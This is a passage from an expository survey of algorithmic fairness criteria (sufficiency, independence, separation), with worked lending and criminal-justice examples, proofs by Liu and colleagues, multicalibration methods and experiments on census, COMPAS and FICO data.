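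The derivation shows a weakness in sufficiency as a rule for distributing benefits. Sufficiency compares approved people only with other approved people, which assumes that the lender's decision justifies their advantage over everyone it refused. But we are trying to find out whether that decision is fair. A lender could refuse nearly all of group 2 and still satisfy sufficiency. The assumption is more plausible for a score that sets what people pay, such as an insurance premium, because people who pay the same price may well have equal claims.

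Baumann and colleagues also consider rules other than equality, such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible. They use the example of a drug that cures cancer but gives some patients severe side effects. Over a year, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life, a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8, and a treated patient without side effects loses nothing. On average, treatment therefore helps only patients with more than a 50% chance of avoiding side effects, and the hospital treats those patients.

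Fewer patients from a minority group are above that threshold, because the people in the drug's trials were unrepresentative. The hospital could satisfy independence by treating more minority patients, but the drug would be likely to harm those additional patients. A patient with a 30% chance of avoiding side effects would lose an average of 0.56 years with treatment and 0.4 without it. The hospital could instead withhold the drug from majority patients who need it, but that would help nobody.

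In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of fairness treat bias as a departure from maximum profit, and so reflect the interests of decision makers. Kasy proposes instead to measure directly how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between and within groups.

### When equal shares are the aim

Independence is most attractive when the recorded outcome reflects past injustice. If discrimination has kept members of group 2 in insecure jobs, they may actually be less likely to repay, and an accurate score will carry that disadvantage into lending. In *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan loosely connect independence with the ideal of a society in which people of similar ability and ambition have similar success. Individuals differ in both, but a defender of independence can argue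 that these differences average out across large groups, so an unequal distribution of jobs or loans between those groups is a sign of unequal opportunity.

People may also have a claim to a favorable decision that doesn't depend on the predicted outcome. Suppose an employer scores applicants by how long they are likely to stay, and women leave more often because they do most of the childcare. A score that satisfies sufficiency may rate a woman below a man who has trained just as hard for the job. If we think their preparation gives them equal claims, we have a reason to violate sufficiency.

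Selecting an equal share of each group can be expensive, and the decision maker often has to pay. Few people would want a bank to make a large loan to someone who cannot repay it, even if past injustice is the reason they cannot. A university or employer can do more, because it can teach people what they had no earlier chance to learn. Texas guarantees a place at a state university to students in the top 10% of their high school class. This in effect satisfies independence across schools, since it covers the same share of students at a poor school as at a rich one.

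A decision made at the same rate in two groups may also affect them differently. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that targeted advertising may tell wealthy people about useful products while steering poorer people towards payday loans. Showing both groups the same number of advertisements would not benefit them equally.

### When people have equal claims not to suffer errors

Separation is attractive if people's claim to a favorable decision depends on their outcome. If people deserve loans because they will repay them, repayers in both groups deserve loans equally, yet the lender refuses a larger share of repayers in group 2. Long would reply that a repayer with a weak credit file would have done no better in the other group.

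The argument is stronger for tasks such as face recognition, where there is already a correct answer. Nobody is more qualified than anyone else to have a camera recognise their face. If the system fails more often for one group and each failure does some harm, nothing about the group's members justifies the extra harm.

For predictions of crime or repayment, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan find equal error rates harder to connect with a moral principle than any other criterion. They defend equal error rates by pointing to burdens on groups rather than to what individuals deserve. Needless detention harms defendants, their families and their communities. If it is more common in a disadvantaged group, the court may be helping to keep that group disadvantaged. This argument supports equal rates of needless detention but not full separation, which also requires equal rates of mistaken release. The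 danger that mistaken releases pose to the public depends mainly on how many there are, not on how they divide between groups.

Equalizing error rates is not always the best response to a gap between groups. Better data may help, but it will not make the rates equal if most defaults follow layoffs that nobody could foresee and one group has less secure jobs. The lender could bear the cost itself by relaxing the threshold for one group, but this would treat people with the same risk differently. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think a large gap is a reason to demand that decision makers invest in accuracy, and sometimes a reason to stop basing the decision on predictions at all.

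### What to believe and what to do

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman accepts that a score with equal predictive accuracy means the same thing in each group. But she objects that this bears on what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns what we do. On this view, even a score that meant exactly the same thing in each group would not settle the main moral question, which is whether we treat people fairly.

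A bank's choice of threshold shows the gap between the two. Let α be the bank's profit from a repaid loan, β its loss from a default, and γ what it could earn by using the money elsewhere. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, show that the bank maximizes its expected profit by approving applicants whose probability of repayment is above

(β + γ) / (α + β).

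If α is 30, β is 60 and γ is 3, the threshold is 63/90, or 70%, and our lender approves everyone who scores 0.8. If α falls to 15, the threshold rises to 84% and the lender refuses everyone. The score is unchanged and still satisfies sufficiency. But the decisions now satisfy independence and separation, because nobody gets a loan, and violate sufficiency, because the base rates differ. Scantamburlo and colleagues conclude that we should judge the whole decision system rather than the prediction, and that the decision maker, not the person who builds the model, should choose the fairness criterion.

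Loi and Heitz's film case shows a limit to Hellman's objection. When people use scores to make their own choices, a score that misleads one group about what to believe also changes what its members do and how well they fare.

Hellman gives more weight to the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In group 1, the lender makes 10 bad loans and refuses 10 people who would have repaid. In group 2, it makes 4 bad loans and refuses 16 people who would have repaid. Someone who saw only these numbers might suspect that the lender cares less about wrongly refusing members of group 2. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. The distinction matters here because the lender applied the same threshold to accurate scores in both groups.

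### Hinsch's single test of procedural fairness

Hinsch argues that the choice of criterion does not depend on context. In his view, a procedure treats people equally only if its predictions are equally reliable for every group. This means that positive predictions must have the same predictive value in every group, and so must negative predictions, which for yes-or-no decisions is sufficiency. In 2023 he favoured error rates as the test, but he now thinks that was a mistake.

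Hinsch argues that we should estimate a person's risk of misclassification by following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which is to use all the information we have when we estimate a probability. A lender knows whom it has refused but not who will repay, so on this view it should estimate the risk of a mistaken refusal by the false omission rate (FOR) rather than by an error rate.

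An applicant may know more than the lender. In Hinsch's example, an airline passenger who knows he has no bomb can use the false positive rate to work out his risk of a false alarm, but the security staff cannot be sure he is telling the truth. Hinsch says they do not always have to act on what passengers know about themselves. He adds that borrowers are often no more certain than the bank about whether they will repay.

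Hinsch also thinks error rates are ambiguous. They may differ between groups because a predictor works less well for one group or because base rates differ, and we have to look at predictive values to find out which. If regulators accepted both tests, he warns, companies would choose whichever suited them commercially, a practice he calls "fairness shopping".

The principle of total evidence does not determine which probability should be equal across groups, because the candidates are based on different information. Before the lender decides, an applicant's risk of a mistaken refusal is 10% in group 1 and 16% in group 2. After a refusal, the chance that it was mistaken is 20% in both groups. For someone who will repay, the risk of refusal is 20% in group 1 and 50% in group 2. Each figure is correct given the information it assumes, so we still need a moral reason to choose which to equalize.

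Predictive values are ambiguous too. Hedden's coin predictor would fail Hinsch's test, although it makes the best possible forecast for each person. The lender that redlined by district would pass, because its approvals and refusals were equally reliable in both groups. Hinsch could still object to that lender, because he also requires that nobody face an unreasonably high risk of error.

Hinsch doesn't claim that a fair procedure guarantees a just result. He assesses distributive justice separately, by asking whether the burdens on individuals are proportionate and whether they fit a just distribution across society. A credit rating lowered because of frequent moves may do far more damage to a poor person than to a well-paid professional. A fair hiring procedure may also leave few women in senior management, which matters because senior managers make decisions that affect everyone. Hinsch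 would treat such results as questions of distributive justice, without calling the procedure unfair. His approach addresses many of the concerns behind independence and separation, but a decision maker still has to weigh a fair procedure against an unjust result.

### Fair and unfair causes

Sufficiency also doesn't depend on why a prediction differs between groups. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (Traag and Waltman, 2022) defines a bias as a direct causal effect that we consider unjustified, such as an effect of race on pay. It calls a result unfair if a bias contributes to it anywhere on the causal path from the group to the result.

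Suppose racial bias lowers some people's incomes, and banks set credit limits by income alone. A model that predicts credit limits from income can satisfy sufficiency, because race provides no further information about the limit once we know the prediction. Traag and Waltman still consider the prediction unfair, because racial bias affected the incomes it uses. If the same income differences had arisen fairly, the model would satisfy sufficiency just as well.

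A prediction can also violate sufficiency without harming or wronging anyone. Suppose people of different religions have different musical tastes, and taste affects whether they play the piano. If we predict taste from piano playing, religion will still help predict taste among people with the same prediction, which violates sufficiency.

Traag and Waltman find similar problems with independence and separation. If men seek thrills more often than women do, a prediction of who will go bungee jumping may violate independence without being unfair. And if racial bias affects who gets a job, a model that predicts employment from income can satisfy separation while reproducing the bias.

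A causal test of fairness requires a causal model, and several models may fit the same data. It also requires a judgment, which data cannot settle, about which effects are unjustified. Even when people agree on the model and the judgment, knowing how a prediction arose may not be enough to decide whether using it is fair. A bank could use predicted credit limits to refuse people who earn less because of racial bias, while a charity could use the same predictions to find those people and offer them cheap loans.

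## Theory and experiments on training a score that satisfies sufficiency

Most developers train a score to predict the outcome as accurately as they can, without any fairness requirement. Liu and colleagues prove that a score nearly as accurate as the best possible one also nearly satisfies sufficiency. Ordinary training can produce a score that violates sufficiency when data are scarce or when the features don't capture a relevant difference between groups, and researchers have developed several methods for those cases.

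### Accurate scores come close to sufficiency

Training minimizes a loss, which is a penalty for wrong forecasts, such as the squared loss (S − Y)². A score's risk, L(f), is its average loss over the whole population, including people outside the training data. Let b = E[Y | X, A] be the best forecast anyone could make from the features and the group together, and let L* be its risk. The excess risk is L(f) − L*. Liu and colleagues' theorem is

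sufficiency gap ≤ 4 · √(excess risk / κ).

The constant κ measures how quickly the loss grows as the score moves away from the best forecast. It is 1 for the squared loss and about 2.9 for the logistic loss in bits, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes. The same bound holds for the calibration gap, the average distance between a person's score and the outcome rate at that score in the person's own group.

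For the squared loss, we can prove a bound of this kind in four steps:

1. The excess risk equals E[(f − b)²], the average squared distance between the score and the best forecast.
2. Among people in one group with the same score, the outcome rate is the average of b. It therefore differs from the score by the average of b − f. Positive and negative differences can cancel in this average, so the average squared distance between the group's rate and the score is at most E[(f − b)²].
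3. The overall outcome rate at a score is the weighted average of the groups' rates. No other number has a smaller average squared distance from those rates, so on this measure they are at least as close to the overall rate as to the score.
4. An average distance is never larger than the square root of the average squared distance. The sufficiency gap is therefore at most √(excess risk).

These steps give a bound without the factor of 4, which comes from looser inequalities in Liu and colleagues' proof. In the earlier example, an advertiser guesses from one website visit whether someone is a programmer. If half the people are women, the best score that ignores sex is 0.53 for visitors and 0.03 for everyone else, and its excess risk is about 0.006. The actual sufficiency gap is about 0.05, while the published bound allows up to 0.32 and the sharper one up to 0.08.

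### Three sources of excess risk

With the squared loss, the excess risk is the sum of three parts:

- **Too little data:** the risk of the trained score minus the lowest risk that any score of the same type could reach.
- **Too simple a model:** that lowest risk minus the risk of the best score of any type that uses the same features.
- **Features that hide group differences:** the variance of b across groups among people with the same features, averaged over all features.

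More data reduce the first part, and a more flexible model reduces the second, though it usually needs more data. Neither affects the third part, which is zero if the group can be determined from the features, or if knowing the group doesn't change the forecast once we know the features. The advertiser's excess risk comes entirely from the third part, so it will stay at 0.006 however many browsing histories the advertiser collects.

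The guarantee is weaker for small groups, because they contribute little to the average loss. For a group that makes up a share p of the population, Liu and colleagues bound the gap by 2 · √(excess risk / (pκ)). With the squared loss and an excess risk of 0.0001, the bound allows a gap of up to 0.2 for a group that makes up 1% of the population.

### Lower bounds

Liu and colleagues also construct a case in which the gap shrinks as slowly as the square root in their theorem. Each person's features are a point on a circle, and the chance of the outcome rises steadily from one side of the circle to the other. With n training examples, ordinary training gets the direction slightly wrong, so its scores are too high on one side and too low on the other. If the groups occupy different sides, these errors produce a sufficiency gap. The excess risk is at most of order 1/n, but with substantial probability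 the gap is at least of order 1/√n. For a group that makes up a share p of the data, the gap is of order 1/√(pn), so the worst-case gap for a group with a 1% share is about ten times 1/√n.

No other training method that produces a score linear in the features can do much better in this case. Without this restriction, a developer could bring the gap to zero by giving everyone their group's base rate as their score.

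The separation gap has a lower bound that more data cannot remove. Liu and colleagues define this gap as the average absolute difference between the mean score of everyone with a given outcome and the mean score of people in one group with that outcome. For the best forecast, the gap is at least C · Q. Q is the average absolute difference between a group's base rate and the overall base rate. C is the share of the variance in outcomes that remains once the features and group are known, so it is zero if perfect prediction is possible.

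For our lender, the base rates of 50% and 32% are each 9 points from the overall rate of 41%, so Q is 0.09. The outcome variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 at either score and 0.41 × 0.59 = 0.242 overall, so C is 0.66. The bound is 0.66 × 0.09, or about 0.06, which is exactly the lender's separation gap.

A less accurate score may have a smaller separation gap, but only by at most 2 · √(excess risk / κ). Similarly, the independence gap, measured between average scores, is at least Q minus that amount. As a score approaches the best forecast, its sufficiency gap must therefore approach zero, but its separation and independence gaps cannot if base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

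### Experiments on census and court records

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions by training logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, on 80% of the records in each of the two datasets mentioned earlier. The census data have 14 features for each person and show whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The Broward County data have seven features for each defendant and show whether they reoffended within two years.

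In the census data, people of different sexes and races with similar scores had similar chances of a high income. When the model did not use the group as a feature, calibration was only slightly worse, and the groups' 95% confidence intervals still overlapped in every score range. One likely reason is that the census records also include whether a person is a husband or a wife, which reveals many people's sex. The intervals also overlapped in most or all score ranges when Liu and colleagues compared people by age, education, type of employer, working hours, or race and sex together.

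They then varied the amount of training data. More census records reduced both the loss and the sufficiency gap, and the sufficiency gap for race approached zero. The separation gap did not shrink. Removing features or restricting the model's weights increased both the loss and the sufficiency gap.

The results on the Broward data were less clear. The sufficiency gap for race fell as the training set grew, while the separation gap settled at about 0.05. But the sufficiency gap for sex stayed at about 0.03. Some of that gap may be noise in the test data, which more training data cannot reduce. If a fifth of the 1,440 or so test defendants were women, a score that satisfied sufficiency exactly would still show a gap of about 0.02 by chance.

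### Is sufficiency too easy to satisfy?

Liu and colleagues conclude that sufficiency is an adequate standard of fairness only where we would expect ordinary training, with enough data, to be fair. The best possible forecast always satisfies sufficiency, so someone who requires only sufficiency cannot object to it, even if it carries the effects of past discrimination into lending.

This is a good argument against making sufficiency the only requirement, but requiring it can still help. COMPAS scores overstate women's risk relative to men's, and a court that insisted on sufficiency would have to correct them. People can also require other conditions alongside sufficiency, such as a limit on needless detention.

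### Multicalibration, step by step

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues worried about a lender that studies most applicants carefully but gives everyone in a poor community the same low score. This practice, like redlining by district, can pass a calibration test for the community as a whole. They proposed multicalibration, which requires the score to be approximately calibrated in every group of a large collection. The collection might contain every group defined by a combination of four features, whether or not they are socially sensitive, and the groups may overlap.

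Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5, or start with the scores of an existing model.
2. Divide the range of scores into narrow intervals.
3. Take one group and one interval, and find the people who are in both. Skip them if there are too few.
4. Compare their average score with the share of them who have the outcome. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, add the difference to all their scores, keeping each score between 0 and 1.
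5. Repeat for every group and interval, and start again until a full pass finds nothing to correct.
6. Replace the scores in each interval with their average.

Several passes may be necessary because a correction for women, for example, can upset calibration among people over 60.

The algorithm can repair the scores of the lender who redlined by district, with 0.56 for the North and 0.26 for the South, if the collection also includes people with strong files and people with weak files. In the North, 80% of people with strong files repay, so the algorithm raises their scores from 0.56 to 0.8. It then raises the scores of people with strong files in the South from 0.26 to 0.8 and lowers everyone else's to 0.2. These four corrections restore the lender's original scores and reduce its average squared error from 0.219 to 0.16. If the collection had included only the two original groups, the algorithm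 would have found nothing to correct.

The algorithm must eventually stop, because every correction moves the scores closer to people's true probabilities. Let α be the tolerance, λ the width of an interval, and γ the smallest group's share of the population. Each correction reduces the average squared distance from the true probabilities by at least α³λγ/16. That distance is at most 1 at the start, so the algorithm makes at most 16/(α³λγ) corrections. If all three quantities are 0.1, the limit is 1.6 million, although the lender needed only four.

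To score new applicants, the developer has to save the corrections and apply them in the same order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) points out.

### The cost in data and accuracy

The algorithm chooses which people to check next based on its earlier corrections. If it keeps consulting the same records, it can end up correcting chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by adding noise to the answers and revealing a group's outcome rate only when the current scores are far from it. Their guarantee still requires an amount of data proportional to log(number of groups)/(α^5.5 γ^1.5). When α and γ are both 0.1, the denominator multiplies that amount by ten million.

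Later researchers have reduced the amount of data required. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) reports that the usual correction methods need an amount of data that grows at least as fast as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the allowed error, while the theoretical minimum grows as about 1/ε³. Halving the error therefore takes at least eight times as much data.

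In theory, a score can be multicalibrated with little loss of accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, starting from any model, we can find a multicalibrated score whose average squared error exceeds the original model's by less than 6α. Corrections that change the original scores substantially make them more accurate. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes, however, that the resulting model is more complicated.

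Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder, to explain why they strengthen calibration rather than equalize error rates. The disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Lowering their predicted risks to equalize error rates would make the predictions less accurate, while giving all of them the same high risk would ignore differences between them. Multicalibration requires a testing company to look for differences in risk within both populations, but it allows the false positive rate to remain higher among Ashkenazi Jews. Multicalibration cannot help if the data contain too few members of a group or if the recorded outcomes are biased.

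### Does multicalibration improve well-trained models?

Records that a developer sets aside for multicalibration cannot be used to train the model. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested whether this tradeoff is worthwhile. They ran correction algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 models trained on five tabular datasets, such as census and mortgage records. For each dataset, they chose 10 to 20 overlapping groups and measured the calibration error in the group where it was largest.

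They also tried isotonic regression, a standard method that adjusts everyone's scores with the same increasing step function. The results below are for a survey of medical spending, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | No correction | Original multicalibration algorithm | Later multicalibration algorithms | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 (86.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.076 (86.4%) | 0.089 (86.4%) |
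| Random forest | 0.083 (86.3%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.101 (86.0%) | 0.084 (86.2%) |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 (71.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.155 (82.8%) | 0.122 (83.1%) |

The neural network and random forest were already well calibrated, and multicalibration brought no statistically significant improvement. It helped naive Bayes, a simple model whose probabilities are often too extreme, but isotonic regression achieved most of that gain. The original algorithm has the same result in every row, probably because its best setting used all the data for corrections and none for training the underlying model.

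The success of isotonic regression suggests that many of these errors were common to all groups. Relabeling the scores in the same way for every group can correct a score that is too high for everyone, but it cannot make a score mean the same thing in two groups if it didn't before. Worst-group calibration error includes both kinds of error, so it can fall a lot without much change in the sufficiency gap.

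Multicalibration helped more on harder problems. On mortgage applications, it reduced the worst-group error by 0.03 to 0.07, even for neural networks and random forests. The neural network lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy, because reaching the lowest group error required setting aside 40% of the training data. The original algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six tests on images and text. The largest improvement was on medical images, from 0.07 to 0.02. On online comments, it reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032.

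*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method, from Meta, that requires developers to list the relevant features but not the groups. It trains a set of decision trees to correct the model's errors, using the model's current score as an additional feature. A tree can then single out, for instance, people over 40 with scores between 0.5 and 0.6. The method repeats this with the corrected scores and stops when they no longer improve on records set aside for checking. If the first round doesn't help, it keeps the original scores.

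In live tests, the method significantly outperformed Platt scaling, which adjusts everyone's scores with one S-shaped curve, on 24 of 27 Meta models. Across more than 120 other models, it improved the logistic loss in 88.7% of cases and overall calibration error in 86.0%. These results are better than Hansen and colleagues' experiments would suggest, and they show that the corrections can make models in commercial use more accurate. But they measure overall performance, not how much the differences between groups shrank.

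Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove that methods like Meta's can achieve multicalibration by rounding the scores only once, at the end, whereas the original algorithm sorts scores into intervals at every step. The guarantee holds only if the models that make the corrections are flexible enough to target a particular group and score range. More flexible models need more data, so these methods do not necessarily need fewer records than the original. They still consider it an open question whether explicit multicalibration is worth the training data it uses.

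### Many groups with little data

If a dataset has hundreds of small groups, a model can have a low average loss and still fit many of the groups badly. A separate model for each group would have too little data. *On Learning Fairness and Accuracy on Multiple Subgroups* (Shui, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a compromise, called a bilevel method because it solves one training problem inside another.

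The method trains a shared neural network, learning a range of plausible values for each of the network's weights. In each round, it picks a few groups at random and trains a temporary copy of the network on each group's data, with a penalty for moving too far from the shared version. It then moves the shared network towards the copies, counting each group equally. To make a prediction, it draws several networks from the shared network's ranges and averages their outputs, without using the person's group.

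Shui and colleagues extend Liu and colleagues' theorem by showing that, when groups are equal in size, the sufficiency gap is at most four times the average distance between the shared score and each group's own best forecast. Their method moves the shared network towards all the groups' networks, which is meant to reduce that distance.

They tested the method on two collections of text:

- **Amazon reviews:** The task was to predict whether a review was positive. The groups were 200 users, from a dataset in which each user had written between 75 and 400 reviews. Compared with ordinary training, the sufficiency gap fell by about 3 percentage points, with a slight loss of accuracy. Gaps for all the methods were between roughly 0.20 and 0.26, and accuracy was about 82% to 83%.
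- **Online comments:** The task was to predict whether a comment was toxic, and the four groups were based on the race it mentioned. The gap fell by 3 to 3.5 points, within a range of roughly 0.06 to 0.12 for all methods, and accuracy stayed at about 92%.

Much of the remaining Amazon gap may be noise, because each user has few reviews. With five reviews in a score range and a true rate of 50%, the observed rate would be off by about 19 points on average. The comments are better evidence, since they involve only four groups.

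Shui and colleagues got good accuracy and sufficiency with penalties between 0.2 and 1. With almost no penalty, the copies fit chance patterns in each user's reviews, and both get worse. A very large penalty lets the network learn almost nothing from the reviews, and accuracy falls to 55%.

Their method assumes that the groups' best forecasts are similar. If people with the same features have very different chances of the outcome in different groups, no shared score can be close to the true chance in every group. As with the advertiser, the developer then needs better features or has to use group membership as an input.

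### Risk scores from language models

A developer can also get a probability from a general-purpose language model without training it on the outcome. Liu and colleagues' theorem still applies to such a score, but we have no particular reason to expect its excess risk to be small.

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) tested this by asking models to estimate from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Two of them, Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, gave Black people lower scores than white or Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. The other models showed no such striking differences, although some versions not further trained to follow instructions scored Black people too high.

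A lender that used either of the two worst models to check incomes, with one threshold for everyone, would reject some Black applicants who were more likely to earn over $50,000 than some white applicants it accepted. Adjusting everyone's scores by the same rule would not fix this. The lender would need income records from each group to find the problem and to correct it.

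## Turning a sufficient score into yes-or-no decisions

A lender has to turn a score into a yes-or-no decision. If the score satisfies independence or separation, so does every decision based on that score alone. This does not hold for sufficiency, since even a perfectly calibrated score usually leads to decisions that violate it.

### How one threshold breaks predictive parity

In the example of the 200 loan files, the approvals satisfied sufficiency only because there were two scores. Suppose the lender uses three, again calibrated within groups.

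| Score | People in group 1 | People in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 50 |

The base rates are 52% in group 1 and 43% in group 2. A bad loan and a wrongly refused loan cost the lender the same amount, so it approves everyone with a score above 0.5, which is 50 people in each group. In group 1, 36 + 6 = 42 of them repay, a PPV of 84%. In group 2, 9 + 24 = 33 repay, a PPV of 66%. The FOR is 20% in both groups, because everyone refused has a score of 0.2.

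People with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 are both approved, and the two groups have these scores in different proportions. This is another example of infra-marginality, since both groups face the same threshold but a larger share of group 1 scores far above it.

*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) shows that if the same scores occur in every group, a common threshold equalizes PPV when only people with the top score pass it. For some distributions, no other common threshold does. In this example, approving only people who score 0.9 gives a PPV of 90% in both groups, but the FOR is 27% in group 1 and 38% in group 2.

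Whether decisions pass the test therefore depends on the threshold as well as the model. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, trained a model on the Broward County records. If the court detains everyone with a predicted risk above 85%, the PPV is 92% for both white and non-white defendants. If it detains everyone above 15%, the PPV is 42% for white defendants and 50% for non-white defendants. The maker of COMPAS defended its score by pointing to equal PPV and FOR, but equality at one threshold is little evidence of equality at another.

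### The pairs of PPV and FOR that a group can reach

In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett show how to find the most accurate decisions that satisfy sufficiency. Their method requires each person's group and a calibrated score with a finite number of values, but not the original features.

Consider one group first. Let π be its base rate, μ the share of its members whom the lender approves, p the PPV and q the FOR. The base rate is the weighted average of the repayment rates among approved and refused people:

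π = μp + (1 − μ)q, and so μ = (π − q)/(p − q).

For a fixed approval rate, a higher PPV therefore means a lower FOR. The lender gets the highest PPV and the lowest FOR by approving everyone above a threshold score and filling any remaining places by drawing lots among the people at the threshold. Any other method would approve somebody with a lower score in place of somebody with a higher one, which would reduce the PPV.

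| People approved | Group 1: PPV, FOR | Group 2: PPV, FOR |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with 0.9 | 90%, 27% | 90%, 38% |
| Everyone with 0.9 or 0.6 | 84%, 20% | 66%, 20% |
| The same, plus 20 of the 50 with 0.2 | 66%, 20% | 53%, 20% |

The lender can also deliberately do worse by deciding some cases at random, ignoring the score. This moves the PPV and the FOR towards the base rate, and deciding every case at random makes both equal to it. On a graph of PPV against FOR, the attainable pairs fill the region between the curve of best pairs and the point where both equal the base rate.

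### Where the two regions overlap

Decisions satisfy sufficiency if both groups have the same PPV and the same FOR, so the lender needs a PPV and FOR pair that lies in both groups' regions. For any overall approval rate, a higher common PPV means fewer mistakes, so the best pair lies on the edge of the overlap. Benger and Ligett's algorithm searches this edge piece by piece. On each piece, the best pair is either at an end or at a solution of a quadratic equation. The chosen pair determines how many people to approve in each group, and the lender can achieve that pair by mixing a threshold with a lottery.

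In the example, group 1 can combine a FOR of 20% with any PPV from 84% down to almost 52%. Group 2 can have a FOR of 20% only if its PPV is at most 66%. To raise the common PPV above 66%, the lender would have to refuse some members of group 2 who score 0.6, and the common FOR would rise. The most accurate choice is a PPV of 66% and a FOR of 20%.

Group 2 keeps its old threshold. In group 1, the lender must approve about 70% of the members, since (0.52 − 0.20)/(0.66 − 0.20) ≈ 0.70. It approves the same 50 people as before, plus about 20 of the 50 people with the lowest score, chosen by lot. About 46 of these 70 repay, which is 66%.

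The algorithm can also look for the sufficient decisions closest to separation, measured by how far each group's true and false positive rates are from the overall rates. In the example, the lender would then approve only people with a score of 0.9: all 10 in group 2 and about 27 of the 40 in group 1, chosen by lot.

| Rule | Approved in group 1 | Approved in group 2 | PPV | FOR | Correct decisions |
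|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 84% and 66% | 20% | 77.5% |
| Most accurate sufficient rule | 70 | 50 | 66% | 20% | 71.6% |
| Sufficient rule closest to separation | 27 | 10 | 90% | 38% | 67.4% |

### Would anyone call this fair?

Of the 20 extra loans to group 1, about 4 are repaid and 16 end in default. The lender loses money, and if default does lasting damage, most of the people the lender meant to favour are worse off too. Nobody in group 2 gains. All 50 people in group 2 with a score of 0.2 are still refused, while a member of group 1 with the same score has a 39% chance of a loan.

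The change also moves the decisions further from the other two criteria. The single threshold satisfied independence because it approved half of each group, but the approval rates are now 70% and 50%. The false positive rate in group 1 rises from 17% to 49%, compared with 30% in group 2. The gap between the groups' true positive rates grows from 4 to 12 percentage points.

The lottery does have one advantage. A second lender that learns only that the first one approved an applicant can infer the same chance of repayment whichever group the applicant belongs to. Hinsch's test of procedural fairness requires this of yes-or-no decisions, so the single threshold fails it, while the lottery has equal predictive values. But the second lender would learn more from the score itself, and sharing the score wouldn't require making 16 bad loans. The example is therefore better evidence against requiring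 equal PPV than against using one threshold.

The rule closest to separation is less strange, since nobody with poor prospects gets a loan. But it refuses 13 members of group 1 who each have a 90% chance of repaying, and all 40 members of group 2 who have a 60% chance.

### Passing over the best applicants

Baumann and colleagues had already studied the problem for scores that vary continuously from 0 to 1. They call a rule fair within a group if everyone it approves is more likely to repay than everyone it refuses. They prove that the most accurate sufficient decisions generally violate this condition in every group but one. A separate threshold for each group can equalize PPV, but it usually leaves the groups with different FORs. To correct this, the lender has to change the number of people it approves in one group without changing their PPV, and no simple threshold does that. It might,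 for example, toss a coin for each person above some cut-off, refusing some of them while approving others who are less likely to repay. (Our example avoids this only because 50 people are tied at the lowest score.)

Requiring equal PPV alone can have an even odder result. Suppose a bank earns 7 from a repaid loan and loses 3 from a default, so it would normally approve anyone with more than a 30% chance of repaying. Its applicants come from two groups of equal size, one with a base rate of 60% and the other with 39%. The bank's most profitable way to equalize PPV is to raise the threshold to 44% for the group with the lower base rate and cut it to 8% for the other.

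If the group with the higher base rate is only a tenth the size of the other, the bank does best with a common PPV of 56%. This is below the smaller group's base rate, so the borrowers it approves in that group must be less likely to repay than the group's average. To approve as many of them as possible at this PPV, the bank lends to everyone in the group whose chance of repaying is below 84% and refuses those most likely to repay.

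Similarly, in Baumann and colleagues' model, a court that considers a missed reoffender ten times as bad as a needless detention would detain everyone with a risk above 15%. To equalize PPV, the court would raise the threshold to 27% for white defendants and lower it to 5% for non-white defendants, and so detain almost all non-white defendants.

### The cost in practice

Benger and Ligett tested their algorithm on three sets of data. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

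| Data | Ordinary threshold | Most accurate sufficient rule | Sufficient rule closest to separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit scores, Black and white borrowers | 88.2% | 86.8% | 86.6% |
| COMPAS scores, Black and white defendants | 66.3% | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| Incomes in California, women and men | 81.9% | 81.7% | Not reported |

The losses are small, at most 1.6 percentage points, but the averages don't show who bears them. With the ordinary threshold on the FICO data, 91% of approved white borrowers and 79% of approved Black borrowers repay. The most accurate sufficient rule brings both figures to 91% by raising the threshold for Black applicants. For white applicants, no threshold gives the required repayment rates among both the approved and the rejected, so the lender has to reject some while approving others with lower scores.

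On the COMPAS data, the sufficient rule classifies Black defendants as likely reoffenders if they score 5 or higher. For white defendants, the nearest threshold to the rule is 6, though the rule itself is not a threshold. This test is only an illustration, because Benger and Ligett assumed the scores were calibrated by giving each score the same reoffending rate for both races.

The income test is more realistic. They trained a model, calibrated its scores separately for women and men, and applied the resulting rule to new people. They repeated this with 100 random splits of the data. The average gap in PPV fell from 3.6 percentage points to 0.5, and the average gap in FOR fell from 3.3 to 0.4. Small gaps remained because the calibration was only approximate. In general, neither gap can be more than twice the largest calibration error.

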